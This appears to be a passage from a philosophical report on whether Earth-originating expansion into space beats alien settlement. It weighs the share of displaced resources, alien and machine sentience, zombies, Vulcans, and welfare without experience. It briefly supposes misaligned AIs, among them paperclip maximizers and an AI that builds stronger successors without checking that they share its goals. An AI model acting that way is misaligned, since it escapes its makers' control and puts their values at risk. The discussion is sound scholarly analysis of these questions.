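Under causal reasoning, you stand to gain 100 galaxies in the sparse universe and 10 in the crowded one, an average of 55. On average, others would have settled 4.5 of those, so s is about 8%. If you count all the copies, 100 galaxies are at stake in the sparse universe and 10,000 in the crowded one. The average is 5,050, of which others would have settled 4,500, so s is about 89%. It is higher because so many people are making the decision in the crowded universe that this universe matters more to the result, even though you think it no more likely than before.

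Causal reasoning can also give a high share. Someone who accepts SIA favors the crowded universe by a thousand to one before making any decision, and then reaches 89% by causal reasoning alone. The share is low only if you ignore the copies in both your probabilities and your choices. Including them in both would count them twice.

Cook found that people who count their copies' choices and hold the total view should act as if other expanding civilizations almost certainly exist, with about 40 in a region the size of the affectable universe. People who care about average welfare should act as if Earth is probably alone, because each civilization has less influence on the average when there are many others.

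Riché suggests that the evidential answer should dominate for someone unsure which decision theory is right, since far more is at stake if their choice is also the choice of countless copies. He concedes that this argument is not fully rigorous. It requires a common scale for stakes under the two theories, and it implies that even a small credence in evidential decision theory can decide the answer if there are enough copies. Someone who finds that suspicious can reasonably keep s low. The 84% is less precise than it looks, because Riché obtained it by measuring areas on one of Cook's published graphs.

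### Late arrivals and later species

Resources may decay while they wait. Riché guessed that others might arrive up to 40 billion years after Earth's settlers would have, by which time many bright stars will have burned out. He put the average loss at only 6%, which lowers 84% to 79%. That low figure depends on a 50% chance that gas, dark matter or dark energy will be the main resource, none of which decays much, and nobody knows how to use dark energy. His figure for the cases where starlight matters and the wait is long was a 20% loss. If we applied that loss everywhere, 84% would fall to 67%. (Anyone who lowers s for this reason should not also lower a.)

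A later species from Earth could raise s, even in a universe without aliens and on purely causal reasoning. Earth may stay habitable for another one or two billion years. MacAskill suggested that 90% could be a reasonable estimate both for the chance that another technological species would evolve after human extinction and for the chance that aliens would settle the same systems. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 99%. Even if s is only 8% from aliens alone, a 50% chance that a later species from Earth would settle the same region raises it to 54%. A delay of 500 million years would put only about a tenth of the region out of that species' reach.

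The chance of such a successor depends on who is right in the same dispute about hard steps. Complex cells and animals would probably survive many disasters that killed every human, so evolution would not have to start from nothing. But if the last step to technology is very hard, a billion years may not be enough to repeat it. On Mills and colleagues' view, the conditions that made humans possible could also allow a successor to evolve, provided the disaster left them in place.

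### Whether others would use it as well

Riché's argument for shifting effort toward alignment also requires a second hypothesis, Civ-Similarity, which is that humanity's civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources as others would. One argument for it is that if we can't tell whether human ancestry makes a civilization better or worse, we should expect human and alien civilizations to be equally valuable in this sense. But this assumes a standard of value that doesn't depend on being human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that what we would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and brains, and if so, our descendants are more likely than aliens to share it. Finnveden made a similar point but noted that the goals of different civilizations might converge.

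The other argument, from selection, is that perhaps only a narrow range of species can reach other stars, and those species resemble each other. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to settle space must have learned to cooperate, which might make it more moral or peaceful. Tomasik answered that a species could also suppress internal fighting through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that doesn't extend to outsiders.

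We can't tell from human history whether we are better or worse than the average civilization. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, pointed out that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and partly to animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. We have no other civilization to compare ourselves with. Even if selection made all the founding species alike, their similarity might tell us little about the machines that replaced them.

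## Whose experience counts, and whether its absence means no value

A civilization that settles galaxies may contain several kinds of mind, and some of them may feel while others don't. Four groups matter here:

- Founders are the species whose technology started the expansion.
- Rulers are the minds that control the resources later on. They may be the founders' descendants, or machines that replaced them.
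- Made minds are the workers, tools and simulated beings that the rulers run for their own purposes.
- Wild creatures are animals that evolved on planets the settlers find, or that the settlers spread to new planets.

The quantity q covers every mind that the settled resources support, not only the alien founders, who may have been extinct for a billion years by the time their probes reach a given galaxy.

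A civilization founded by sentient beings can end up replaced by machines that feel nothing. Tomasik cites Bostrom's scenario in which agents built purely to compete replace beings who care about fun, leisure and relationships. This might happen even if a single AI ruled its whole planet. Caspar Oesterheld suggested that such an AI, expecting alien rivals, might rush to build stronger successors without being able to check that they shared its goals. If the last successor feels nothing and runs no minds that feel, the founders' rich inner lives add nothing to q.

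Conversely, a large AI that feels nothing itself could run programs that suffer, which Tomasik called "suffering subroutines". Some of the programs it uses for its calculations, such as those that learn from reward and penalty, may resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer. He argued that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, and scientists and engineers to design them. It might also simulate evolution on many planets to learn what kinds of aliens to expect, or simulate battles in fine detail to plan a war.

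Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rulers feel and, if they don't, a 40% chance that the minds they make do. Then q is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, nearly twice the 0.3 we would get from the rulers alone. The 40% is the weakest part of this estimate, because a ruler that doesn't care about feelings has no reason either to avoid or to prefer making minds that feel. The figure therefore depends on whether the most useful programs happen to be sentient. We would also need to re-estimate the average value a, because nobody would have designed these minds to enjoy their lives.

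We also can't assume that artificial minds are equally likely to be sentient whether humanity's descendants or aliens create them. Tomasik expected simulations run by humanity's descendants to be sentient more often than those run by a random alien civilization, because people tend to simulate beings like themselves.

Wild creatures probably matter less to q because animals on planets use almost none of the energy that a settled galaxy could supply. Earth, for example, intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Wild animals would matter more if the settlers simulated them in large numbers or barely used the galaxy. In a galaxy that contained only Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, wild animals might be the only beings with experience. Some of them would exist even if nobody settled the galaxy, which is a small exception to the rule that an unsettled galaxy counts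 as zero.

### Why the founders still matter

The AI researcher Nate Soares argued that whether the founders were conscious matters even if they are long gone, because a species that evolved consciousness is more likely to have goals that involve it. Its machines may inherit those goals. Such a species might fill galaxies with joyful lives because it values joy. It might also create misery on purpose, out of cruelty or a desire for revenge. Misery is hard to want without some idea of what it is, so a species that never felt anything would probably produce joy or misery only as a by-product.

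Conscious founders make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. Soares thought the worst outcomes, caused by sentient and sadistic aliens, would be fairly rare. He expected most galaxies settled by non-sentient species to look acceptable or neutral by human standards.

This argument holds only if the founders keep control of what they build. Soares guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves by accident with misaligned AI, and in those cases knowing that the founders felt would help us little in predicting what follows. Where the founders do keep control, learning that they felt should raise our estimate of q and widen the range of outcomes behind the average a. An average of 0.6 could mean that every galaxy is worth 0.6, or that four in five are worth 0.9 and the fifth is worth −0.6.

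### Zombies and Vulcans

So far, this report has treated a galaxy without experience as worthless. That follows from sentientism, the view that only beings with experience matter morally for their own sake. Many people find this view obvious. According to *AI Mimics and AI Children*, how we value an alien or a robot depends crucially on whether it really feels anything.

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher Chalmers tests this view with zombies, imaginary beings that are as similar to humans as possible but have no experience. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to hit either one conscious human or five zombies, and you choose which. Chalmers would save the human, and he reports that many people agree, though not all. In another case, the choice is whether to save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of humanlike zombies. People disagree widely about this case, and his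 own intuition is unclear.

In practice he would kill the chicken. He leans towards thinking that zombies don't matter, but he isn't sure enough to risk a moral disaster on that scale. He argues that if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, it is reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. Displacing an unfeeling alien civilization is more like killing a planet of zombies than killing five, so sentientists who would save one human over five zombies may still hesitate to displace the aliens.

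Sentientists also disagree about which experiences a being needs to matter morally. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans" (named after the *Star Trek* aliens) who consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. They may still devote their lives to science because they judge it important. He thinks that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and that killing one is about as bad as killing a human.

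To support this, he asks about humans whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if the tiny step from faint feelings to none made a huge moral difference. If they matter only a little, then people with muted emotions matter less than everyone else, which he finds monstrous too. One possible reply is that this step is not tiny, because a being with even faint feelings has something at stake, whereas a Vulcan may have nothing.

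Smithies takes roughly that side in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He agrees with Chalmers that zombies don't matter for their own sake, but argues that any good explanation of why they don't also applies to Vulcans. His example is a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. The blob is conscious, yet nothing seems to go well or badly for it. Chalmers replies that even if blobs don't count, we could draw the line at conscious thought or action, which would still include Vulcans.

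*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests an intermediate position. Perhaps nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for the Vulcan, but that could itself be a misfortune compared with the life the Vulcan might have had. We would then have strong moral reasons to give Vulcans the capacity for feeling if we could.

For a galaxy full of Vulcans, q is 1 because they have experience. But if value is the balance of happiness and suffering, a is zero, and displacing them loses no more value than displacing machines. If knowledge and achieved goals also count when a conscious being has them, a could be high. So if we found out that aliens were sentient, we still wouldn't know much about the loss unless we also knew whether they had pleasant or unpleasant feelings, or we had decided that value doesn't require such feelings.

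### Preferences without experience

Some philosophers deny that value requires experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, start from three standard theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain. Desire theorists count getting what you want, and objective-list theorists count goods such as knowledge and achievement whether or not you enjoy them. Only hedonism plainly requires experience, since a desire, for example, can be fulfilled without the person ever finding out.

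Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a being can have desires without experience. Their main example is a kind of AI agent that stores its goals and memories as text and uses a language model to plan. When researchers gave one such agent, in a simulated town, the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, it invited every resident and worked their suggestions into its plans. Its conversations with them are hard to explain without mentioning what it was trying to achieve. Similarly, if advanced aliens visited Earth, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

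The next step is a principle they call Simple Connection, which says that if a being can have any of the things that make a life go better, its life can go better or worse. So if satisfied desires make a life go better, and an alien that feels nothing can have satisfied desires, its life can go well.

They defend this with another version of the zombie, one whose only experience is an unchanging white visual field. This zombie is conscious, but that doesn't seem to make its satisfied desires any more valuable. If the white field is replaced with a constant mild pleasure, they think the satisfied desires still gain no value. They conclude that adding experience is not what makes other things valuable.

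Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that the pleasure in this example makes no difference because it has nothing to do with what the zombie wants. If an AI instead wanted to help people and felt satisfied when it succeeded, Veit thinks most of us would agree that success improves its life. He also objects to Simple Connection. Health is plausibly one of the things that make a life go better, and an orchid can be healthy, but it doesn't follow that the orchid has welfare.

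*Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (Lee, 2025) defends a similar position by asking what welfare could mean for something without experience. You can ask whether you are better off than your neighbor, but it makes little sense to ask whether you are better off than McDonald's. Lee concludes that consciousness is what makes something able to be better or worse off, even if experiences aren't the only things that affect how well off it is.

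The orchid is a better objection to Simple Connection than to alien welfare, since an orchid doesn't make plans or change them when they fail. The comparison with McDonald's is harder to answer, because a company does both. Still, neither example explains why experience should be necessary. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that insisting on experience without a compelling reason is fallacious, and calls the habit "consciousist". Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, finds it strongly intuitive that a zombie's life is never good or bad for the zombie, but he finds considerable drawbacks in every explanation he examines. Chalmers's own explanation, which he calls speculative, is that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so knowledge and friendship become valuable only when such a being has them.

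A machine that wants only paperclips gets exactly what it wants by turning a distant galaxy into paperclips. If satisfied desires are valuable regardless of what they are for or whether anyone feels anything, that galaxy may be very valuable. This is an awkward consequence of desire theories, and anyone who rejects it needs to restrict which desires count. One obvious restriction is to require experience.

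Besides desires, autonomy might give a being moral standing without consciousness. Mogensen considers this possibility in *Once More Without Feeling*, though he also points to plausible views on which only conscious beings could be autonomous. *Consciousness ain't all that* (2024) argues for taking seriously the idea that moral status depends on what a mind can do, and that experience may contribute relatively little.

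### If experience is not what it seems

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, gives a different argument against sentientism. He assumes that the mind consists entirely of physical processes. Then either experience doesn't really exist, as he believes, or it exists but is very different from how it seems from the inside. If it doesn't exist, it can't be what makes anyone matter. He also gives two arguments that it shouldn't have a special moral role even if it does exist.

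One argument concerns borderline cases. Suppose human experience is a certain way of broadcasting information across the brain. An alien brain would probably do something similar in some respects and different in others. If experience is nothing more than the physical process, there may be no fact about whether the alien's version is similar enough to count as experience. People would have to decide whether to call it that, and Kammerer thinks a being's moral status shouldn't depend on a choice of words.

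His other argument is that if looking inward gives us a false picture of what pain is, we should trust it less as evidence that pain is bad, even though this seems obvious to anyone who pays attention to their own pain.

Kammerer would base ethics on something like desires instead, since we can define a desire by what it makes a creature do. He doesn't expect a sharp line between creatures that matter and those that don't. Desires range from the simplest attraction or aversion, which some researchers attribute even to bacteria, to a human's wish to see someone else flourish. He thinks the more sophisticated ones matter more. Leonard Dung defended sentientism against these arguments in 2024. Kammerer replied in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that the defense has three flaws.

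Kammerer acknowledges that someone who thinks experience is more than a physical process can reject both arguments. The first also fails for anyone who accepts that moral status, like many other properties, has borderline cases.

The argument about pain is stronger because it relies on fewer assumptions, but it only lowers our confidence that experience is valuable. It doesn't show that an unfeeling alien's desires have any value.

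If the argument from borderline cases succeeds, we could know everything about how an alien mind works and there could still be no fact about whether it has experience. Part of the uncertainty that q represents would then be about what to count, and no discovery could remove that part.

### Unfeeling aliens with worthwhile goals

A civilization might also be valuable even if its existence benefits no one. Some people think the universe is better for containing complex cultures, or many different ones, just as some environmental ethicists think a forest matters in its own right.

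Soares sorted aliens by whether they are conscious and whether their goals have any worth that humans could recognize. He called those with worthwhile goals "brethren", however strange they are. The others are "squiggle maximizers", which fill the universe with something pointless, as a paperclip maximizer would. His guess at how common the four kinds are, from most to least, was:

| | Worthwhile goals | Pointless goals |
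|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | 1st | 2nd |
| Conscious | 3rd | 4th |

He held this ranking with little confidence, and it reflects his view that most advanced aliens may well lack experience. A strict sentientist would place no value on either kind in the top row unless they run other minds that feel, but Soares thought the difference between the two kinds could matter a great deal.

He found it plausible that humans, on reflection, would strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures living their lives to an empty one, even if none of the creatures were conscious. He imagined trading with a race of crystals that have no feelings but do have a long history, a very unfamiliar culture and interesting things to say. He thought we might not care much whether they had experiences. He still expected a galaxy to be worth considerably more if it were guided by human values than if such aliens controlled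 it.

A sentientist can reply that the humans in this story supply much of its value, because they enjoy the crystals' company. Displaced aliens would mostly have lived in galaxies that no human ever visited, so a fairer test is a civilization of crystals that no feeling being ever meets. We may also be imagining that the crystals have feelings without noticing it. Soares himself warned that people attribute consciousness too readily, even to stick figures in comic strips, and the same habit could make an unfeeling culture seem more valuable than it is.

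*Defending Sentientism* also raises the worry that lists of objective goods tend to favor whatever humans consider important. We can at least check such a list against what feeling creatures like, but for unfeeling aliens we could rely only on our own taste. These replies weaken the case for unconscious brethren, but they don't refute someone who still prefers the crystals to bare rock after setting aside both the company and the imagined feelings.

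### Adding a value for unfeeling civilizations

Let n be the average value of a unit of resources that others settle without supporting substantial experience. If 60% of unfeeling civilizations have worthwhile goals and are worth 0.5 per unit, while the rest are worth nothing, n is 0.3. The expected loss from displacement is then

s(q·a + (1 − q)n)

and expansion under human values adds e minus this amount. With e = 1, s = 0.8 and a = 0.6, as before, it adds:

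| | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1 |
| n = 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| n = 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Going from certainty that the aliens are sentient to certainty that they aren't now changes the result by s(a − n). Doubt about sentience matters less as n approaches a, and doesn't matter at all when they are equal. Someone who values alien cultures for their own sake may therefore have little use for an estimate of q, but will care a great deal about s.

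The same person should reconsider m, the value of what a misaligned AI does with its resources. Setting m to zero because the AI's factories feel nothing relies on the premise that n drops.

A positive n also changes when a higher probability of sentience makes displacement look better. This happens whenever a is below n. If n is zero, a must be negative, but if n is positive, it can happen even when sentient aliens' galaxies are worth more than empty ones. Suppose that sentient and non-sentient aliens would build equally valuable cultures, worth 0.3 per unit, but that the sentient aliens would suffer somewhat more than they enjoy, which subtracts 0.2. Then n is 0.3 and a is 0.1, and expansion from Earth adds 0.92 if the aliens are sentient and 0.76 if they aren't.

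## How likely aliens and their machines are to have experience

Humans are the only technological species we know, so every estimate of q starts with us and depends on how typical we are. Some philosophers think we should assume we are typical until we learn otherwise. Others think consciousness evolved in humans by accident and would not evolve in most other intelligent species. Most of this debate is about species that evolve, but q depends on whatever ends up using the galaxies, which may well be machines.

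### The Copernican argument

Since Copernicus, astronomers have learned to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that we don't occupy a special place in the universe. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) extend this assumption to consciousness. They start with "behaviorally sophisticated" beings, meaning those that pursue complex goals and communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whether or not they feel anything. Aliens that store food for one another, avoid dangers well in advance and coordinate at a distance with flexible signals would qualify.

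Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that such beings evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If humans were the only ones with experience, or nearly so, we would be extraordinarily lucky for no apparent reason, as if Earth were at the exact center of the universe. They conclude that we should assume by default that we are not special in this way.

This doesn't yet show that most aliens are conscious. If 10% of sophisticated species were conscious, we would be only mildly lucky to be one of them. As a rough guide, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a companion paper by Pober and Schwitzgebel, suggests that we would be strikingly lucky if the share were 2%, and less so if it were 20%. So the argument from luck makes a share of a few percent implausible but does little to distinguish among shares above a fifth.

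Schwitzgebel and Pober appeal to symmetry. If some sophisticated aliens lack experience, there is presumably a reason, such as an inability to learn flexibly or to represent themselves. Until we find some such important difference, they think we are justified in attributing consciousness to any sophisticated species, though they don't say how confident we should be.

The appeal to symmetry is weaker than the argument from luck. Some important difference may separate conscious species from the rest, but we might not recognize it, or it might be common. We can't look for it in aliens who haven't evolved yet. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a good theory of consciousness might one day show that we were lucky to have neurons.

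### Objections to the Copernican argument

One objection is that everything is special in some respect. Any particular sequence of five playing cards has less than one chance in 300 million of being dealt, so an improbable hand needs no explanation. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush does call for an explanation, because it is striking and valuable as well as improbable. They think consciousness is more like a royal flush than an ordinary hand, since many people regard it as the source of moral status or meaning in life.

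Another objection is that the comparison group is arbitrary. Humans are special among things that contain carbon, for example, because that group includes lumps of coal. But we already know that coal isn't conscious, and the Copernican assumption applies only where we lack such knowledge.

A more serious difficulty is that only a conscious being can notice that it is conscious. We could not have found ourselves to be an unfeeling species, however common such species were, so perhaps the fact that we are conscious needs no explanation. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss a version of this problem. They say that if "observers" must be conscious, we can't use the principle to infer whether aliens in general are. They suggest counting any behaviorally sophisticated being as an observer instead. That avoids the problem, but they don't show that it is the right way to count.

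Suppose either all sophisticated species are conscious or only one in ten is, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If we could have been any of these species, finding that we are conscious favors the first possibility by ten to one, which raises its probability to 91%. The probability stays at 50% if we could only have been a conscious species, because we would then find ourselves conscious either way.

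The self-indication assumption, which favors possibilities with more observers in our position, also gives ten to one here. This holds even if only conscious beings count as observers, because the first possibility contains ten times as many conscious beings for a given number of species. Anyone who uses the assumption to argue that aliens are common therefore has a reason to think those aliens are conscious.

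The premise of a thousand species is less cautious than Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest. They call it extremely conservative, citing a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy. In *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, an interview in Nautilus, Schwitzgebel described the view that we are alone as a respectable minority opinion. But Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

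This matters little for q, which applies only if there are others to displace. A thousand species would mean one per billion galaxies. Hanson and colleagues expected each expanding civilization to end up with at most 30 million galaxies, which implies at least 33 civilizations per billion galaxies. If their model is roughly right, there are more than enough species for the Copernican argument.

### Whether other materials can support experience

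In the companion paper, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that conscious experience doesn't require the materials that make up life on Earth. Philosophers call something "substrate flexible" if it can be made of different materials, or substrates. A cup, for example, can be made of glass or ceramic, though not of air. Pober and Schwitzgebel think consciousness is substrate flexible because sophisticated species probably have many different chemistries, and it would be surprising if only those with ours were conscious.

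Much of their evidence comes from chemistry. All known life builds its proteins from the same twenty or so amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of alternative sets with comparable properties. Silicon can form a much wider range of stable compounds in sulfuric acid, which forms clouds on Venus, than in water. Chemists they cite think life with silicon chains is almost certainly impossible, but life in such an environment might use carbon for its long molecular chains and silicon for many of the parts attached to them. They see no reason why an organism with an unfamiliar chemistry could not grow large and develop the fast signals between cells that a brain needs.

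Suppose that 20% of a thousand sophisticated species are conscious. It would be an odd coincidence if all 200 had our chemistry and every species with a different chemistry felt nothing.

Critics of substrate flexibility have mostly attacked a different argument, in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave as before and report no change, so presumably they would still be conscious. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block answer that no chip could do exactly the same job. Neurons respond to blood flow and to gases that drift through their membranes, and they change internally in ways that may not affect their signals until much later, so perhaps only another neuron could do everything a neuron does.

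Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with the critics that humanlike consciousness may well require something very like human cells, but they say aliens might have a different kind of consciousness. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, compares this to flight. It may be impossible to copy exactly how an eagle flies, but bats and insects fly in their own ways.

This reply seems good, at least for aliens that evolved. It also makes it harder to estimate a, the average value of what sentient aliens do with a unit of resources, because the less their experiences resemble ours, the less we can say about whether those experiences are pleasant.

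None of this shows that computer chips can support experience, and the two philosophers disagree about what to assume. Pober thinks we should assume that today's chips cannot support it until we have a reason to think otherwise, as we would with any other material. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept minds made of unfamiliar materials, we need a reason to exclude silicon. If computers will run most of the universe, q depends far more on who is right about chips than on whether alien biology uses different amino acids.

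### Whether alien machines would be mimics

Schwitzgebel and Pober are more skeptical about machines built on Earth because many of them imitate us. They compare these machines to the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the toxic monarch. Birds can normally tell from a monarch's bright wings that it is poisonous. The viceroy's wings look the way they do because of how birds react to monarchs, so we can't tell from them whether the viceroy is poisonous too.

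A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is another simple mimic. People usually say hello to greet someone, but the toy says it only because its designers knew how children would react. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are, at their core, much more elaborate mimics. Their initial training rewards them only for matching patterns in human text. We should expect a model to write movingly about loneliness whether or not it feels lonely, because lonely people wrote some of that text.

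The mimicry argument removes a reason to think that such machines have feelings, but it doesn't show that they feel nothing. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a machine might come to have real feelings as a way of imitating them well. Still, they think we should assume that an alien who steps out of a spaceship and greets us is conscious, but withhold judgment about a social robot that leaves a factory and behaves the same way.

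Schwitzgebel and Pober expect aliens to design probes that explore, measure, experiment and repair themselves. There is little reason to build a probe that imitates someone when nobody is around to fool or delight. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore tentatively suggest assuming that sophisticated visitors are not mimics, even if they are machines.

That seems right about what probes are for, but their ancestry might complicate matters. An alien species could make its first capable AIs as humans did, by training them on its own writing, and the minds in its probes might descend from those AIs. Schwitzgebel and Pober say the mimicry argument would no longer apply to models trained mainly on their success in the world. Machines that had spent a million years mining asteroids and copying themselves would probably meet that condition, whatever their ancestors were like.

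Even if alien machines aren't mimics, the case for their consciousness is weaker than the case for the species that built them. Under the appeal to symmetry, we should look for an important difference between conscious and unconscious beings, and whether a mind evolved or was manufactured is an obvious candidate. Schwitzgebel and Pober deny that engineered life is intrinsically inferior. But our only certain example of consciousness is a product of evolution, so it gives us better evidence about other evolved beings than about machines.

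The machines may also be too simple for the argument to apply. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, which only guard a galaxy, might never need to communicate or cooperate in complex ways. Most of a galaxy's resources could go to such machines, even if a few brilliant minds controlled them.

### The case that consciousness was an accident

In 2022, Nate Soares put the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at 1:2 or 1:3, a probability of 33% or 25%. He added that there was about a one-in-four chance that his understanding of the subject contained huge mistakes, in which case he didn't know what odds to give.

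Soares suspects that experience was a fairly contingent result of our evolutionary history, and that other species could develop science without it. To show that achieving difficult goals doesn't require experience, he imagines a time machine that outputs a random series of actions and resets the universe unless a chosen result follows. If the chosen result is a universe full of paperclips, the machine will keep resetting until something builds probes, defends them from attack and sends them to other stars. The machine would look like a brilliant planner without doing any thinking.

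The example proves only that such a thing is conceivable. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply to similar thought experiments that nothing of the kind could evolve, because the obvious way to keep acting as if you have a long-term memory is to have one. That is a good argument against the evolution of machines that don't think, but Soares's argument requires only minds that think without feeling, and it is less obvious that those wouldn't evolve.

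His argument about sneezing addresses such minds more directly. Suppose people always silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, and this remark was what made them matter morally. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as people, but those reasons explain only the sneeze, so seeing a dog sneeze wouldn't show that it made the remark too. Similarly, experience might be something that human brains do in addition to the processing that produces intelligent behavior. Aliens could then share the behavior and its causes without having experience.

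Soares also thinks people attribute consciousness too readily because they use their own minds as a model to predict what other people will do, and then apply the same method to anything else that behaves intelligently. He argues that if we don't understand how consciousness works, we shouldn't assume that it is simple or that there is only one way to build a mind.

Tomasik, by contrast, leaned toward thinking that intelligent civilizations tend to end up conscious, because consciousness seems to have arisen more than once among animals on Earth and seems useful for planning, manipulating mental images and modelling oneself. However, he worried that these reasons might only reflect his inability to imagine intelligence without consciousness, which is close to Soares's complaint.

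The disagreement depends largely on whether experience comes with useful abilities such as planning and self-modelling. If it does, almost any species capable of spaceflight would have it. If a species could have those abilities without experience, the Copernican can still ask why we were lucky enough to have it, and Soares can answer that a species without it would never have raised the question. This again raises the unsolved problem of who counts as an observer.

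Turning Soares's odds into a value for q takes some extra assumptions, because "many" and "few" are not numbers. Suppose "many" means 80% of species, "few" means 5%, and 50% are sentient if his models are badly wrong. The expected share of sentient species is then 30% at odds of 1:3 and 35% at 1:2. The chance that his models are badly wrong contributes 12.5 points, over a third of each figure. These are shares of species rather than of settled galaxies, so they are only a rough guide to q.

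### Superintelligence without experience

Even if nearly every alien species is sentient, its machines may not be. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider argued that the greatest intelligences in the universe are probably "postbiological", meaning they grew out of civilizations that were once biological. Judging by our own history, she thinks the change may take only a few hundred years, which is far less time than a journey to another galaxy would take.

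She suspects that such intelligences would have little use for consciousness. In humans, it seems to accompany new tasks that require attention. A learner has to think about every turn of the wheel, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can drive mostly without thinking. A superintelligence would be an expert at everything, so it might do everything without conscious attention and drop consciousness as inefficient.

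This argument assumes that a superintelligence would run out of new problems. A civilization with equally clever rivals might never run out, since they could keep surprising each other. The argument also relies on the fact that human brains can attend to only a few things at once. It isn't clear whether a mind without that limit would experience nothing or would experience more at a time. Even if the ruling intelligence felt nothing, it might run simpler minds that still had to learn and so might have experience.

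Schneider also doubts that experience would appear by accident. The properties that make a chip good at processing information may not produce experience, which might require deliberate "consciousness engineering". Engineers might try to avoid creating experience, because a company that accidentally built a sentient robot to clean up nuclear reactors could face accusations of slavery and perhaps a ban on its product. If alien engineers have similar worries, a species could fill its factories with unfeeling machines because it cares about suffering.

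These considerations don't determine q, but they could lower it a great deal. For example, if 90% of founders are sentient, a third of their civilizations produce sentient successors, and civilizations with unfeeling founders never do, then q is 0.3.

### What experts expect of digital minds

We have better data on what people think about machines from Earth. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to estimate the chances that computers could have subjective experience. The experts worked on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting or related subjects. Their median estimates were 90% that such computers are possible in principle and 73% that someone will ever create one. Only 12% of the experts put the chance of creation below half.

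Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They counted only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. They told participants to ignore minds created by other civilizations, so the answers are not estimates of q.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports similar results from AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will have subjective experience was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and their median estimate that it never will was 10%. The mean for "never" was 29%, because some researchers were very skeptical. The public's median for "never" was 25%. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers was also about 25% confident in 2023 that AI would be conscious within a decade.

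The 90% figure is the most relevant one for distant galaxies, because a civilization that has had millions of years to develop its technology could presumably build any possible kind of mind. But it might never want to build minds that feel, or it might run only one for every billion that don't. So for galaxies controlled entirely by machines, 90% is more like an upper limit on q than an estimate of it.

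### Doubt about aliens and doubt about all machines

Much of the doubt about alien machines applies equally to machines from Earth. Let d be the probability that machine experience is possible. Suppose that machines will run both futures, and that if machine experience is possible, both Earth's machines and the aliens' machines will have it. Expansion from Earth is then worth

d(e − s·a)

per unit. If machine experience is impossible, both futures are worthless and it makes no difference who gets the galaxies.

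With e = 1, a = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the part in brackets is 0.52. If d is 0.5, the value of expansion is half that, or 0.26. If the same 50% doubt applied only to the aliens, expansion would be worth 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.76, nearly three times as much.

Shared doubt shrinks the stakes but can't change whether expansion is good or bad, while doubt about only the aliens can. Suppose Earth's settlers would use space badly, so that e is only 0.4. If everyone is sentient, expansion loses 0.08 per unit. With a shared doubt of 50%, it still loses 0.04, but if the doubt is only about the aliens, it gains 0.16.

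There could also be doubt about Earth's machines alone, and the mimicry argument is an example. It applies to machines that learned to imitate people, but probably not to alien probes. If there were a 50% chance that Earth's settlers felt nothing, and no doubt about the aliens, expansion would be worth almost nothing:

| Who may lack experience, with a 50% chance | Value of expansion per unit |
|---|---|
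| Nobody | 0.52 |
| Aliens only | 0.76 |
| Both, or neither | 0.26 |
| Earth's settlers only | 0.02 |

Some arguments against machine experience clearly apply to machines from Earth as well as alien ones. Biological naturalists think that computers lack something that living bodies have, so they are skeptical that any computer has experience. Schwitzgebel's post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) finds neither of the two main versions of this view entirely compelling, but if either is right, it counts against experience in digital settlers from anywhere. Schneider's efficiency argument also applies to any superintelligence, including one from Earth.

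Soares's argument comes closest to applying only to aliens. We know that humans have experience, however unlikely we were to evolve it. Our descendants can preserve it by keeping their biological bodies or by copying the relevant features of the human brain into machines, but aliens who never had experience would have nothing to preserve. The mimicry argument matters less if the settlers are very different from today's language models.

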